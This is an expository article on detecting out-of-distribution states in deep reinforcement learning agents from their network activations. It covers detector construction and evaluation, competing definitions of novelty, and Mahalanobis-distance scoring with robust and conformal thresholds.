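# Out-of-distribution detection in deep reinforcement learning agents using network activations

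## Reinforcement learning agents, their activations and how a detector is scored

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to act through trial and error. For such an agent, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising, while the agent runs, that it has reached a state its training would never or almost never have produced. Most agents today are neural networks. For a given input, each unit in the network outputs a number, called its activation, and the activations of one layer form a vector. If familiar states give vectors that lie close together, a vector far from them suggests that the state is new.

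Building a detector on this idea requires choosing which layer's activations to use and which training checkpoint to take them from. Both choices depend on how training for reward changes the network's features. Training might strengthen the features that help the agent act and weaken those that would have responded to out-of-distribution inputs. In that case, the last layer of the fully trained agent would be a poor choice.

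### From a frame to an action

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to reinforcement learning, defines a state as a complete description of the environment and an observation as a partial one. For an agent that plays Pong, the Atari 2600 game in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth, the environment is the game, and its state includes the ball's speed and direction. The agent observes only the pixels on the screen. A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so such agents usually receive the last four frames together. Papers often use "state" more loosely for whatever the network takes as input, as in "OOD state".

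At each step the agent picks an action, such as up, down or stay, and the game returns a new observation and a reward, which is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The aim of training is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). In practice later rewards usually count for less, so the sum, called the return, is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ slightly below 1. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

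In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used a small network. They reduced each 210 × 160 colour frame to an 84 × 84 greyscale image and stacked four of these, giving 28,224 input numbers. The first hidden layer slides 16 filters, each 8 × 8 pixels, across the image in steps of four pixels. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels it covers and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. This produces 16 grids of 20 × 20, or 6,400 activations, each of which depends on one small patch of the screen. The second layer slides 32 filters over those grids and produces 2,592 activations, each of which depends on a patch 20 pixels wide. Each of the 256 units in the third layer takes a weighted sum of all 2,592, so it can respond to something spread over the whole screen, such as the difference in height between the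 ball and the paddle.

Early layers are near the pixel input and late layers are near the output; neither term refers to training time. The penultimate layer is the last hidden layer, which here has 256 units.

A policy network outputs one number per action, called a logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Logits of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 for up, down and stay become probabilities of about 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11, and the agent draws its action from these. A separate output unit can take the same 256 activations and estimate V(s), which is how well the game will go from the current state. The policy output only compares the available actions with each other, so it can give one action a probability close to 1 even when the agent is about to lose.

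Most experiments on this subject use one of two training algorithms. One is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between collecting data with the current policy and making several passes of updates over that data. The updates make an action more likely if it turned out better than the value estimate predicted, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to change its probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in one round. The policy and value estimate may share a network or have separate ones. If they are separate, a detector can use the penultimate layer of either.

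The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues estimates Q(s, a) for every action in its last layer instead of outputting a policy. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a small share of random moves. DQN trains on random samples from a memory of past play. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the 2015 version added a periodically refreshed copy of the network to keep the training targets steady.

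Training runs for millions of frames, and researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, along the way. The training data change as the network changes. Mnih and colleagues note that if the estimated best action switches from left to right, the agent starts to collect its experience on the right side of the screen. So a state that the finished agent almost never visits may have been common early in training.

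### Failure without warning

The Pong network still returns three probabilities that add up to one when its input is a screen of random noise, so the form of the output doesn't distinguish a familiar screen from a meaningless one. The score doesn't help much either, because an action can take thousands of steps to affect it. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test suite for detectors, call this danger silent performance degradation.

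In Pong, for example, the opposing paddle follows the ball's height, so an agent can work out where the ball is from where its opponent is. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, built a variant in which the opponent stands still whenever the ball is heading for the agent. A human player would find this no harder, but agents that had come to rely on the opponent's position play worse. Across 17 games and about thirty variations, most of them simplifications, every type of agent they tried lost a significant part of its score, while people in an online study with 128 players adapted. IMPALA, a pixel-based agent with a larger network, remained above human level on average. SCoBots, one of several types of agent tested that work from lists of objects instead of raw pixels, lost the least, about 20%.

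Performance can also fall without collapsing. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, changed the engine power of a simulated lunar lander partway through its flights, and the average reward fell from 213.5 to 81.0. They deliberately avoided changes that would make the agent crash at once. A detector is most useful when behaviour has degraded but there is still time to hand control to a person or to a simpler, safer controller. Failures are more serious outside games. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an industrial robot that works beside people, where a new work setting could cause it to make a fatal movement.

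### How to build a detector

Detectors use different signals and scoring methods, but nearly all are built in the same way. The builder runs the trained agent in its training environment and records the states it visits. These reference states define what counts as normal. For each one, the builder records a signal, which may be the observation, the network's output or a layer's activations, such as the 256 numbers of the penultimate layer in the Pong agent. The builder then fits a model of normality, which can be as simple as the mean and spread of the recorded signals. The model gives each new state a novelty score, which is higher the less the state resembles the reference states, and the detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. This procedure requires no examples of OOD states, which is useful because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong.

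Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 detectors in six environments. For each agent they collected 90 clean episodes, each a complete run of the game. They used 30 to fit the detectors, 20 to record how scores normally change during an episode, 20 to set the threshold and 20 for testing. The separation matters because a model fits the data it was trained on better than new data from the same source. A threshold set on the fitting episodes would therefore be too low, and the detector would flag more normal states than intended.

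They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the clean scores, so 5% of normal states score above it. In *OOD-RL-Bench* the same group used a stricter threshold for one detector, the highest clean score. They also trained ten agents per environment for the later comparison and counted each agent as one observation, because all of an agent's episodes reflect the same learned behaviour. Many experiments in this field use only one or two trained agents, so their margins are less reliable. The 15 detectors score observations, actions and transitions rather than the agent's activations, but the same procedure can be applied unchanged to detectors that use activations.

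### How to score a detector

At a fixed threshold, a detector has a false alarm rate, which is the share of normal states it flags, and a detection rate, which is the share of OOD states it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random OOD state scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two OOD states score 7 and 4, and three normal states score 1, 3 and 5. The OOD state scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 4 against 5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

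A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when its threshold is set to catch most anomalies. The best detector in the comparison by Mittag and colleagues had an average AUROC of 0.958, but at thresholds low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous steps, it also flagged 12.8% of the clean ones.

Novelty scores often drift upwards during an episode even when nothing is wrong, because the later stages of a game are harder to model. If an experimenter introduces a fault a third of the way in and compares scores before and after it, any detector whose scores drift upwards will appear to work. Mittag and colleagues instead ran a clean twin of each faulty episode from the same random seed and compared the two at the same step. On the lunar lander, one detector had an AUROC of 0.90 when scores were compared within episodes and 0.54 when they were compared with the clean twin. When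 they labelled the later part of entirely clean episodes as anomalous, eight of the 15 detectors still appeared to detect an anomaly. Danesh and Fern computed their AUROCs within episodes, so drift may have inflated some of those figures.

The choice of test cases also affects a detector's score. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro aimed to evaluate detectors on altered environments in which the trained agent fails, whereas Danesh and Fern left out changes that caused quick failure because they considered a crash trivial to detect. If one detector had an AUROC of 0.9 on one benchmark and another had 0.8 on the other, the scores would be little help in deciding which detector is better. The disagreement over test cases stems from the question of what exactly makes a state novel.

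Even a sound AUROC leaves out how rare OOD states are. Suppose an agent passes through 1,000 states, of which 10 are OOD, and its detector has a 5% false alarm rate and a 90% detection rate. It catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 5% of the 990 normal states, which is about 50. Of roughly 59 alarms, then, about 50 are false, or 85%. In general, if a share p of states is OOD, the share of alarms that are true is

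dp / (dp + f(1 − p)),

where d is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. With p at 1% and d at 90%, f has to fall to about 0.9% before even half the alarms are true. With one OOD state in 10,000 it has to fall to about 0.009%.

Computer security has the same problem. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson argued that intrusion detection is useless without a very low false alarm rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits his argument and finds that most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around one in a hundred. An Atari game runs at 60 frames a second and the agent typically acts on every fourth frame, so it makes 900 decisions a minute. A detector that checks every decision with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 45 false alarms a minute during normal play.

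An agent's states come in sequence, and a broken sensor usually stays broken, so a detector can wait for several high scores before it raises an alarm. The leading detector in the comparison by Mittag and colleagues averages its last 20 scores. For faults of medium severity, averaging raised its AUROC by 0.040 compared with using single scores. Another detector in their suite adds up evidence over time and sets its threshold from the highest total in each clean episode, so its false alarms are counted per episode rather than per state.

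The detection delay is the number of steps from the start of the anomaly to the first alarm after it. If no alarm comes, Mittag and colleagues record the last step of the episode, so the average delay depends partly on how long the episodes are. It also depends on the false alarm rate. A detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps on average without having detected anything, so a short delay is only good evidence of detection if the false alarm rate is low.

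## What counts as a novel state for an agent

Researchers disagree about what a detector should find. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning has no comprehensive definition of OOD detection. Papers often merge four reasons for calling a state novel: the agent never visited it in training, it has a low probability under the training distribution, the environment has changed, or the policy cannot handle it. A state can easily be novel in one of these senses and ordinary in the others.

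### Four notions of novelty

An unvisited state is one missing from the training data. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, call this the most conservative view of the unknown. It appeals to safety engineers because they already know from training how the agent behaves in visited states. But it does not allow for generalisation. A lunar lander's position and speed vary continuously, so it practically never meets exactly the same state twice, and a detector of unvisited states would raise an alarm at almost every step.

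An improbable state is one that the training process would hardly ever produce. Let d(s) be the share of its time that the process spends in state s, or a density if states are continuous. Then s is improbable when d(s) is below some small number ε. An unvisited state can still be quite probable, such as a lander position halfway between two familiar ones. The term "OOD state" refers to improbable states, and most detectors try to identify them. However, a density depends on how the states are represented. A network can map two screens that differ in thousands of pixels to nearly the same activations, and two screens that differ in a few pixels to very different ones. A state can therefore be improbable in pixel space but not in activation space, or the reverse.

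Whether an environment has changed depends on the process that produces the states, so an ordinary state can still occur in a changed environment. The environment has changed if it starts episodes differently, shows the agent a different observation of the same state, moves to different next states after the same action, or gives different rewards.

A state is unhandled when the agent's policy does much worse from it than the best possible policy would. If V\*(s) is the expected return of the best possible policy from state s, and V^π(s) is that of the agent's policy π, then s is unhandled when V\*(s) − V^π(s) exceeds some tolerance. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) uses this gap in its definition of good generalisation, and also requires the agent's own value estimate to be accurate. Using the gap excludes states that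 are bad under any policy. For example, once the Pong ball has passed the paddle, the point is lost whatever the agent does, so the state has a low value but no gap. Researchers rarely know V\*, so in practice they measure lost reward or count accidents.

### The training distribution depends on the policy

Unlike an image classifier, whose training set exists before training starts, a reinforcement learning agent collects its own data. Each policy π has its own distribution of visited states, d^π. If training passes through K policies and spends equal time on each, the combined data follow the average of d^π₁ through d^π_K. However, a detector's reference states usually come from only the last policy.

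These two distributions can differ greatly. Suppose a state takes up 5% of the agent's experience in the first tenth of training and 0.001% afterwards. Its share over all of training is about 0.5%, which is 500 times its share under the final policy. The agent has trained on that state many times, yet a detector fitted to the final policy's behaviour would score it as highly unusual.

Witty and colleagues divide states according to how an agent could reach them. On-policy states are those that the trained agent visits with more than negligible probability. Off-policy states are those that the trained agent rarely or never visits but some other policy could reach. Unreachable states are valid under the rules of the game, but no policy can reach them from the usual starting position. They make cleaner tests than off-policy states, because an outsider without the training records cannot tell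 whether the agent visited an off-policy state in training.

The policy also complicates the other notions. Haider and colleagues distinguish three causes of unknown situations: a change in the environment after training, too little exploration during training, and insufficient learning, which includes forgetting. The last two don't require the environment to change. An agent that explored little can enter a room it never visited in a building that hasn't changed, and a training update can leave an agent unable to handle a state it used to handle.

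After deployment, an agent's own actions can also turn a small change into a larger one. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium et al., 2022) describes an agent that drives into a shelf because someone has moved it. Products fall off, block the way and damage the agent. Only the shelf's position had changed at first, but the agent now faces a series of situations far from anything in its training.

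### Sensory and semantic anomalies

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the terms that most later work on changed environments uses. A sensory anomaly changes the agent's observations but not the environment's dynamics. A semantic anomaly changes the dynamics, meaning the transition function P(s′ | s, a). They call detecting either kind generalised OOD detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car trained by day, for which night is a sensory shift and a change in tyre friction is a semantic one.

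Nasvytis and colleagues borrowed their terms from image classification, where a semantic shift is a change in the labels, such as when pictures of a new kind of animal appear. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so they define a semantic shift as a change in the dynamics instead. Their terms replace Danesh and Fern's "sensor-injected" and "dynamics-injected" anomalies. They also correct a 2023 definition that used "OOD" only for changed dynamics and left observation faults without a name. A single event can be both kinds of anomaly. In a hailstorm, for example, ice obscures a car's cameras and also makes the road slippery.

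The two terms describe where a change enters, which is a poor predictor of how easily a detector will find it. On the lunar lander, Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors against nine faults. The best detector for random sensor noise had an AUROC of 0.999. When the sensors instead reported the lander's state from a few steps earlier, the best AUROC was 0.697. Both faults are sensory, but every delayed reading is a genuine state from a normal flight, so a detector that looks at one state at a time sees nothing abnormal. Nasvytis and colleagues built similar cases, in which sensor noise keeps its size but becomes correlated over time. They proposed a time-series detector, DEXTER, because existing detectors did poorly on most of these cases. Results for semantic anomalies vary as much. The best AUROC was 0.927 when Mittag and colleagues exaggerated every movement of the lander, and 0.636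 when they did so only on steps where the main engine fired.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides one step of interaction more finely, into five parts: the starting state, the observation, the way the policy is run, the transition and the reward. A shift occurs when the mechanism behind any of these changes. Learning does not count as a shift, even though it changes which states the agent visits.

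They also show that a change can be undetectable at first. For example, an agent might start on the left side of a room with probability 0.7 and see the correct side through its camera. If someone then mirrors the camera and lowers the probability of a left start to 0.3, the agent still sees "left" 70% of the time. The change can't be detected from the observations until the agent moves and the picture shifts in the wrong direction.

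Müller and colleagues take a more abstract approach and describe an environment by a context c, which determines its possible states and its dynamics. The context could represent gravity, friction or traffic. Some contexts are normal and the rest are anomalous. The task is to find a function p that gives every normal context a higher value than every anomalous one. The agent never observes the context, so a detector has to infer it, and in safety-critical settings it must do so within a few steps. The weakness of this definition is that someone must first decide which contexts are normal. Müller and colleagues point to engineering practice, where designers specify the conditions a system must handle. If a car has to drive safely in any weather, its designers can classify rain as normal even if it hardly ever rained in training.

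### Four hard cases

Many games generate their levels at random, and an agent trains on a limited number of them. A new level from the same generator is unvisited, but the generator could just as easily have produced it during training, and the environment hasn't changed. Whether the agent can handle it depends largely on how many levels it trained on. Some researchers have nevertheless tested detectors on whether they flag such levels. Müller and colleagues criticise these tests, along with tests that turn the screen upside down, as ordinary image recognition with little bearing on realistic anomalies. A generated level can still break the pattern of training, as when the coin in the game CoinRun is somewhere other than at the end of the level.

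A change of background colour has no bearing on the task, but agents differ in how well they handle such changes in appearance. Wibowo and colleagues collected results for agents that control a simulated robot hand from camera images. When the colours and textures of the scene changed, the success rate of one agent, SRM, fell from about 67% to 59%, while that of another, VRL3, fell from about 90% to zero. (They estimated the first figure of each pair from published learning curves.) Whether a state counts as unhandled therefore depends on the policy. The classification of a new background is also open to dispute. Under Nasvytis and colleagues' definition, it is a sensory anomaly if one regards it as a change in how the scene looks, whereas Wibowo and colleagues treat a fixed background as part of the starting state.

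Changed gravity is the opposite case, because the environment is novel while the state at first is not. Danesh and Fern altered gravity partway through episodes of CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the average reward fell from 500 to about 405. At the moment of the switch, the pole and cart were wherever normal play had put them, so a detector given only that state would have been correct to classify it as ordinary. Over the next steps, the pole falls slightly too fast or too slowly, and it may later reach an unusual angle.

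The fourth case comes from Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of line segments, earns reward the first time it crosses each one, and has to avoid five enemies. Witty and colleagues built a copy of the game that let them edit its state, and trained a DQN agent on the normal version. They then started a game with one segment already filled in. This put the agent slightly closer to completing the level, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude. In a larger set of trials, they filled in between one and four segments or started the player in a random position. The agent often stood still and died without crossing any segments.

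Most of the loss came from the policy and not from the altered game being harder, since an agent trained with segments already filled earned 77% of the normal agent's usual reward. The normal agent's value estimates were too high in all the altered games, so they gave no warning of the loss. An agent given more varied experience, by starting each training episode with 50 random moves, earned almost twice as much in the altered games as the standard agent. Checkpoints from before the end of training also performed slightly better than the final one.

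Amidar fits neither the sensory nor the semantic definition, because the screen shows the true state of the board and the rules are unchanged. In Wibowo and colleagues' terms, only the starting state has changed. The agent had seen filled segments and the player's starting position in every normal game, but never both at once.

### Novel states and dangerous states

Haider and colleagues measured how much the choice of definition matters for safety. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 test episodes. They then froze the policy and ran 100 episodes with each of five changes: a box twice as large in each dimension, a box 20 times heavier, a sphere in place of the box, a box placed near the edge of the table, and a box sliding at a constant speed. They counted an episode as safety-critical if the object fell to the floor, or onto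 the table from more than 10 cm. The unchanged task had no safety-critical episodes.

One comparison covered three detectors, each fitted to 100 normal episodes and based on a different idea of similarity. The first measured the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded states. The second, a recurrent network, predicted the next several states from the sequence so far and used its prediction error as the anomaly score. The third, PEDM, predicted the next state from the current state and action, so its error reflected the environment's dynamics. None of them used the agent's activations.

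In the first evaluation, every step in a changed environment counted as OOD. The detectors' average AUROCs were 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90, which suggests that the choice of detector hardly matters.

In the second evaluation, Haider and colleagues tested whether an alarm would have come early enough to prevent a drop. They set each threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from normal episodes. They then replayed every episode that ended in a drop and stopped the arm at earlier and earlier steps, until the drop no longer happened. An alarm counted as timely if it came before that point. The ranges below cover the three detectors.

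| Change | Successes in 100 episodes | Episodes with a drop | AUROC | Drops with a timely alarm | Episodes without a drop that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 14 | 52 | 0.99 | 83–98% | 98–100% |
| Heavier box | 82 | 30 | 0.76–0.78 | 10–43% | 40–56% |
| Sphere | 56 | 36 | 0.97–0.98 | 58–81% | 97–98% |
| Box near edge | 89 | 12 | 0.73–0.83 | 67–92% | 52–86% |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 0.95–0.98 | 18–32% | 100% |

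On average, the detectors gave timely alarms for 52%, 55% and 65% of the drops, with PEDM the best. They also raised alarms in 81% to 85% of the episodes without a drop. Haider and colleagues count these as false positives and conclude that OOD detection is sensitive but not specific. However, all of those episodes took place in a changed environment, so the alarms correctly indicated a change even though no drop occurred.

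The heavier box shows why the definition matters. At rest it looks exactly like the normal box, and its weight has no effect until the arm touches it. The nearest-state detector gave a timely alarm for 3 of the 30 drops and PEDM did so for 13, although the arm could have prevented all 30 by stopping in time. In the test with the box near the edge of the table, the physics was normal but the box was in an unusual position. The nearest-state detector flagged 11 of those 12 drops in time and PEDM flagged 9.

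These figures come from one trained policy on one task, and they depend on the fallback. Stopping the arm could prevent only 27 of the 68 drops of the moving box, so even a perfect detector would have scored about 40% there. A fallback that put the box down gently might have made the same alarms more useful.

### What a detector on activations can track

A layer's activations are a fixed function of the network's current input, which for the Pong agent is the last four frames. At best, a detector can therefore use the network's learned features to estimate how improbable that input is under the policy that collected the reference states. It has no record of which states the agent visited earlier in training.

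Such a detector can flag a changed environment only after the change affects its input, which often happens soon. When Mittag and colleagues made one of the lander's engines stick, a simple density estimate reached an AUROC of 0.919, because the fault pushed the lander into unusual states. Four stacked frames also contain a little information about motion, so altered gravity might be detectable within a few steps. A delayed but otherwise normal observation would be much harder to detect.

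Some evidence suggests that activations also relate to how well the policy performs. Witty and colleagues measured the distance between last-layer activations in the altered Amidar games and those in training. The distances were greatest for filled segments and random starting positions, which also reduced the agent's performance most. However, this correlation covers only a few kinds of change in one game, and Witty and colleagues did not test whether a threshold on the distance would have separated good episodes from bad ones.

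The link could also fail because a network may ignore things that matter. Müller and colleagues call this the generalisation-detection dilemma. Researchers often train agents to disregard whatever is irrelevant to the task. A car trained to ignore the landscape beside a motorway, so that it drives equally well everywhere, might also ignore the first signs of a forest fire. Müller and colleagues want an agent that drives sensibly past the fire and still reports it. But if the network produces the same activations for a burning hillside as for a green one, no score computed from those activations can distinguish them.

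## Measuring distance between activations

When a new state changes the activations, a detector must measure how large the change is. Straight-line distance from the average reference state is a crude measure because some activations vary a lot during normal play and others hardly vary. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by comparing each deviation with the normal variation in its direction. Lee and colleagues used it in 2018 to find unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues adapted it to agents in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and called their method MDX.

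### The Mahalanobis score

For each reference state s, the builder records the penultimate activations f(s) and the action the agent took. The next step is to sort the states by action and fit a separate model to each group. If the agent took action a in n of the recorded states, the mean for that action is

μₐ = (1/n) Σᵢ f(sᵢ)

and the covariance matrix is

Cₐ = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(sᵢ) − μₐ)(f(sᵢ) − μₐ)ᵀ.

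The diagonal of Cₐ holds the variance of each activation, and the other entries measure how pairs of activations vary together. For a new state, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the group for action a is

Dₐ(s) = (f(s) − μₐ)ᵀ Cₐ⁻¹ (f(s) − μₐ).

The novelty score M(s) is the smallest of these distances over all actions. A state therefore counts as normal if its activations resemble those that usually accompany at least one of the agent's actions.

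Activations are grouped by action because the output layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the penultimate activations. To choose different actions in different states, the network has to separate those states in the penultimate layer. In Pong, the "up" states might form one cluster and the "down" states another. A single mean for all states could then lie in the empty space between the clusters, and a detector that measured distance from it would score activations in that space as the most normal.

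If the activations in each group follow a Gaussian distribution, the threshold can be read from a standard table. Multiplying by the inverse covariance is equivalent to rotating and rescaling the activations so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Dₐ is then a sum of m squared standard Gaussian variables, where m is the number of activations, so it follows the chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. Only 5% of normal states should exceed the 95th percentile of this distribution, which is 5.99 for two activations and 67.5 for fifty.

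For a layer with two uncorrelated activations, x and y, with mean (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25, the score is x²/4 + y²/0.25. The point (3, 0) scores 9/4 = 2.25, and the point (0, 1.5) scores 2.25/0.25 = 9. With a threshold of 5.99, the detector flags (0, 1.5) but not (3, 0), although (0, 1.5) is half as far from the mean in Euclidean distance. This is because 1.5 is three standard deviations from the mean for y, while 3 is only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean for x.

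Correlations also affect the score. Suppose instead that x and y both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) scores 1.05 and the point (1, −1) scores 20. Each activation is only one standard deviation from its mean in both cases, but the combination in (1, −1) hardly ever occurs. Similarly, the altered Amidar games were new mostly in how they combined familiar elements.

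### Too many activations, too few states

The covariance matrix is the difficult part to estimate. With 512 activations in the penultimate layer, for example, each matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. If the agent took an action in 512 or fewer recorded states, that action's matrix has no inverse and the formula fails. It also fails if a unit outputs zero in every recorded state, because the unit's variance is then zero.

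Even when the inverse exists, a small sample gives misleading scores. With 50 Gaussian activations, a normal state should score 50 on average. If the builder estimates the mean and covariance from 1,000 states, new normal states score about 53 on average. With only 100 states, they average about 104, well above the threshold of 67.5, so the detector flags most of them. This happens because the estimates fit random variation in the sample that new states don't share. Consecutive frames make the problem worse because they are nearly identical, so 1,000 frames from a few games contain much less information than 1,000 frames from separate games.

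A builder can first reduce the 512 activations to, say, 50 values with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the reference activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The builder keeps only the first 50 directions. The covariance matrix then has 1,275 distinct entries, which the builder can estimate reasonably well from a few thousand states.

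However, PCA discards the directions in which normal states vary least, which are the ones where a deviation would have raised the Mahalanobis score most. In the two-activation example with variances of 4 and 0.25, reducing to one dimension keeps x and drops y. This retains 94% of the variance, but the point (0, 1.5), which scored 9, now scores 0. PCA would also drop a unit that is inactive throughout normal play and becomes active only when something strange appears. To catch such deviations, a detector can also score how much of a new activation vector lies outside the directions that PCA kept.

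### The robust version

A few odd states among the reference states can also distort the fit and hide other outliers, an effect statisticians call masking. Suppose a single activation has recorded values of −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 20. The value of 20 raises the mean to 3.3 and the variance to 57. A new value of 10 then scores only 0.78, well below the one-dimensional threshold of 3.84, even though it is far from the five ordinary values.

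The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) method avoids masking by fitting the mean and covariance to the most tightly packed subset of the reference states, often a little over half of them. This is the subset whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which reflects the volume the points take up. Trying every subset would take too long, so the usual algorithm starts from a random one, computes its mean and covariance, measures the distance of every reference state from that mean, and keeps the closest states as the new subset. Each round lowers the determinant or leaves it unchanged, and the algorithm repeats the process from many random starts. A final correction enlarges the covariance, because the most tightly packed subset varies less than the whole sample. In the example above, fitting only the five ordinary values gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 2 before the correction,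 so the new value of 10 scores 50.

An agent's reference states can easily include a few unusual ones, such as the frames just after it loses a life or finishes a level. The robust version stops these from inflating the covariance. It may also flag them when they recur in normal play, because it treats rare but legitimate states the same way as recording errors.

### Tests on Atari games

Zhang and colleagues found their detectors effective on Atari games, classic control tasks and driving scenarios. They tested three kinds of abnormal state: observations with random noise, observations with adversarial changes (small alterations computed from the agent's own network to mislead it), and OOD observations. Zhang's team created the OOD observations by replacing a random share of an agent's observations with observations from another environment, according to Müller and colleagues.

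A poor result in such a test is weak evidence that the network responds to normal and abnormal frames alike, because the fault may lie in the detector. Suppose half the test frames are abnormal, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy, and that with the same agent and frames the plain detector reaches 50% and the robust one 90%. The penultimate layer must then respond differently to the abnormal frames, and the plain detector misses this only because its mean and covariance describe normal play badly.

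A detector can do worse than guessing. On a balanced test set, accuracy equals (d + 1 − f)/2, where d is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. An accuracy of 45% would mean that the detection rate is 10 percentage points lower than the false alarm rate. The false alarm rate must then be at least 10%, although a 95% threshold should give 5%. The low accuracy could arise because the new frames trigger little response in the network, so its activations stay close to the normal average, or because PCA removed the directions that distinguish the new frames from normal ones.

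Müller and colleagues object that these tests are too easy to reveal much about reinforcement learning. A frame from another game has different objects, colours and textures, so an ordinary pretrained vision model could very likely detect it. They also consider it unrealistic that an attacker could alter observations directly and use the agent's network to compute the changes, and they point out that the detector evaluates each frame separately. If they are right, a detector that recognises frames from another game may still miss a subtle fault. Failure on those frames would be more informative, because the detector would have missed a change obvious to anyone looking at the screen.

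### Does a 95% threshold give 5% false alarms?

The chi-squared threshold depends on the activations being Gaussian, which they can't be in most agents. Hidden units typically can't output less than zero, so many activations are exactly zero in a large share of states and positive in the rest. PCA helps somewhat because each principal component is a weighted sum of many activations, and such sums tend to be closer to Gaussian than the individual activations are. But this tendency is weaker when activations are strongly correlated, as they often are within a layer.

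For a unit that outputs either 0 or 1, the false alarm rate can depend heavily on how often the unit is active. If the unit is active in a fraction q of normal states, its mean is q, its variance is q(1 − q), and an active state scores (1 − q)/q. When q is 20%, the score is 4, just above the threshold of 3.84, so the detector flags every active state and has a false alarm rate of 20%. When q is 30%, the score is 2.3, and the detector never raises a false alarm.

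Whatever the shape of the distribution, the reference states in a group have an average squared distance of exactly m from their own mean. With 50 dimensions the average is 50, so at most 50/67.5, or 74%, of them can exceed the 95% threshold of 67.5. Without the Gaussian assumption, the table value guarantees only this loose limit.

By contrast, taking the minimum over actions can lower the false alarm rate. A state that belongs to the "up" group has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold for "up", but the detector flags it only if it also exceeds the thresholds for all the other actions. Suppose there is one activation and two actions, and the two groups have means of 0 and 3 and a variance of 1. The detector passes everything between −1.96 and 4.96. When it flags a state from the group around 0, the state is almost always below −1.96, so the false alarm rate is about 2.5% instead of 5%.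 If the groups are very far apart or identical, the rate stays at 5%. The stated rate is therefore an upper limit for Gaussian activations with a known mean and covariance.

The lower false alarm rate comes with a lower detection rate. In this example, a new state halfway between the groups, at 1.5, scores 2.25 and passes, even if the agent never produced such an activation in training. Each additional action adds another region where the detector flags nothing, and some Atari games have 18 actions. The builder could instead compare each state only with the group for the action the agent is about to take. This stricter test would restore the 5% false alarm rate under the Gaussian assumption.

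Actions are also less natural groups than the categories of an image classifier. An agent may move up in many different situations, so the states for one action can form several clusters that a single Gaussian describes poorly. Some actions have the same effect. In Breakout, the fire button only launches the ball, so pressing it while the ball is in play has the same effect as staying still, and training does not push the network to separate the two. PPO also samples its actions from the policy's probabilities, so two nearly identical states can end up in different groups.

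The simplest remedy for an unreliable false alarm rate is to set the threshold from the scores of held-out normal states, as Mittag and colleagues did in their comparison. Conformal prediction chooses this threshold so that the false alarm rate has a guaranteed upper limit, whatever the distribution of the activations. With 999 held-out states and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score, and a new normal state has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. Zhang and colleagues use conformal prediction in a variant of their detector that doesn't assume Gaussian activations. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2025) combine it with class-specific Mahalanobis distances for cases where the mix of classes differs between training and use. An agent's mix of actions could also change after deployment.

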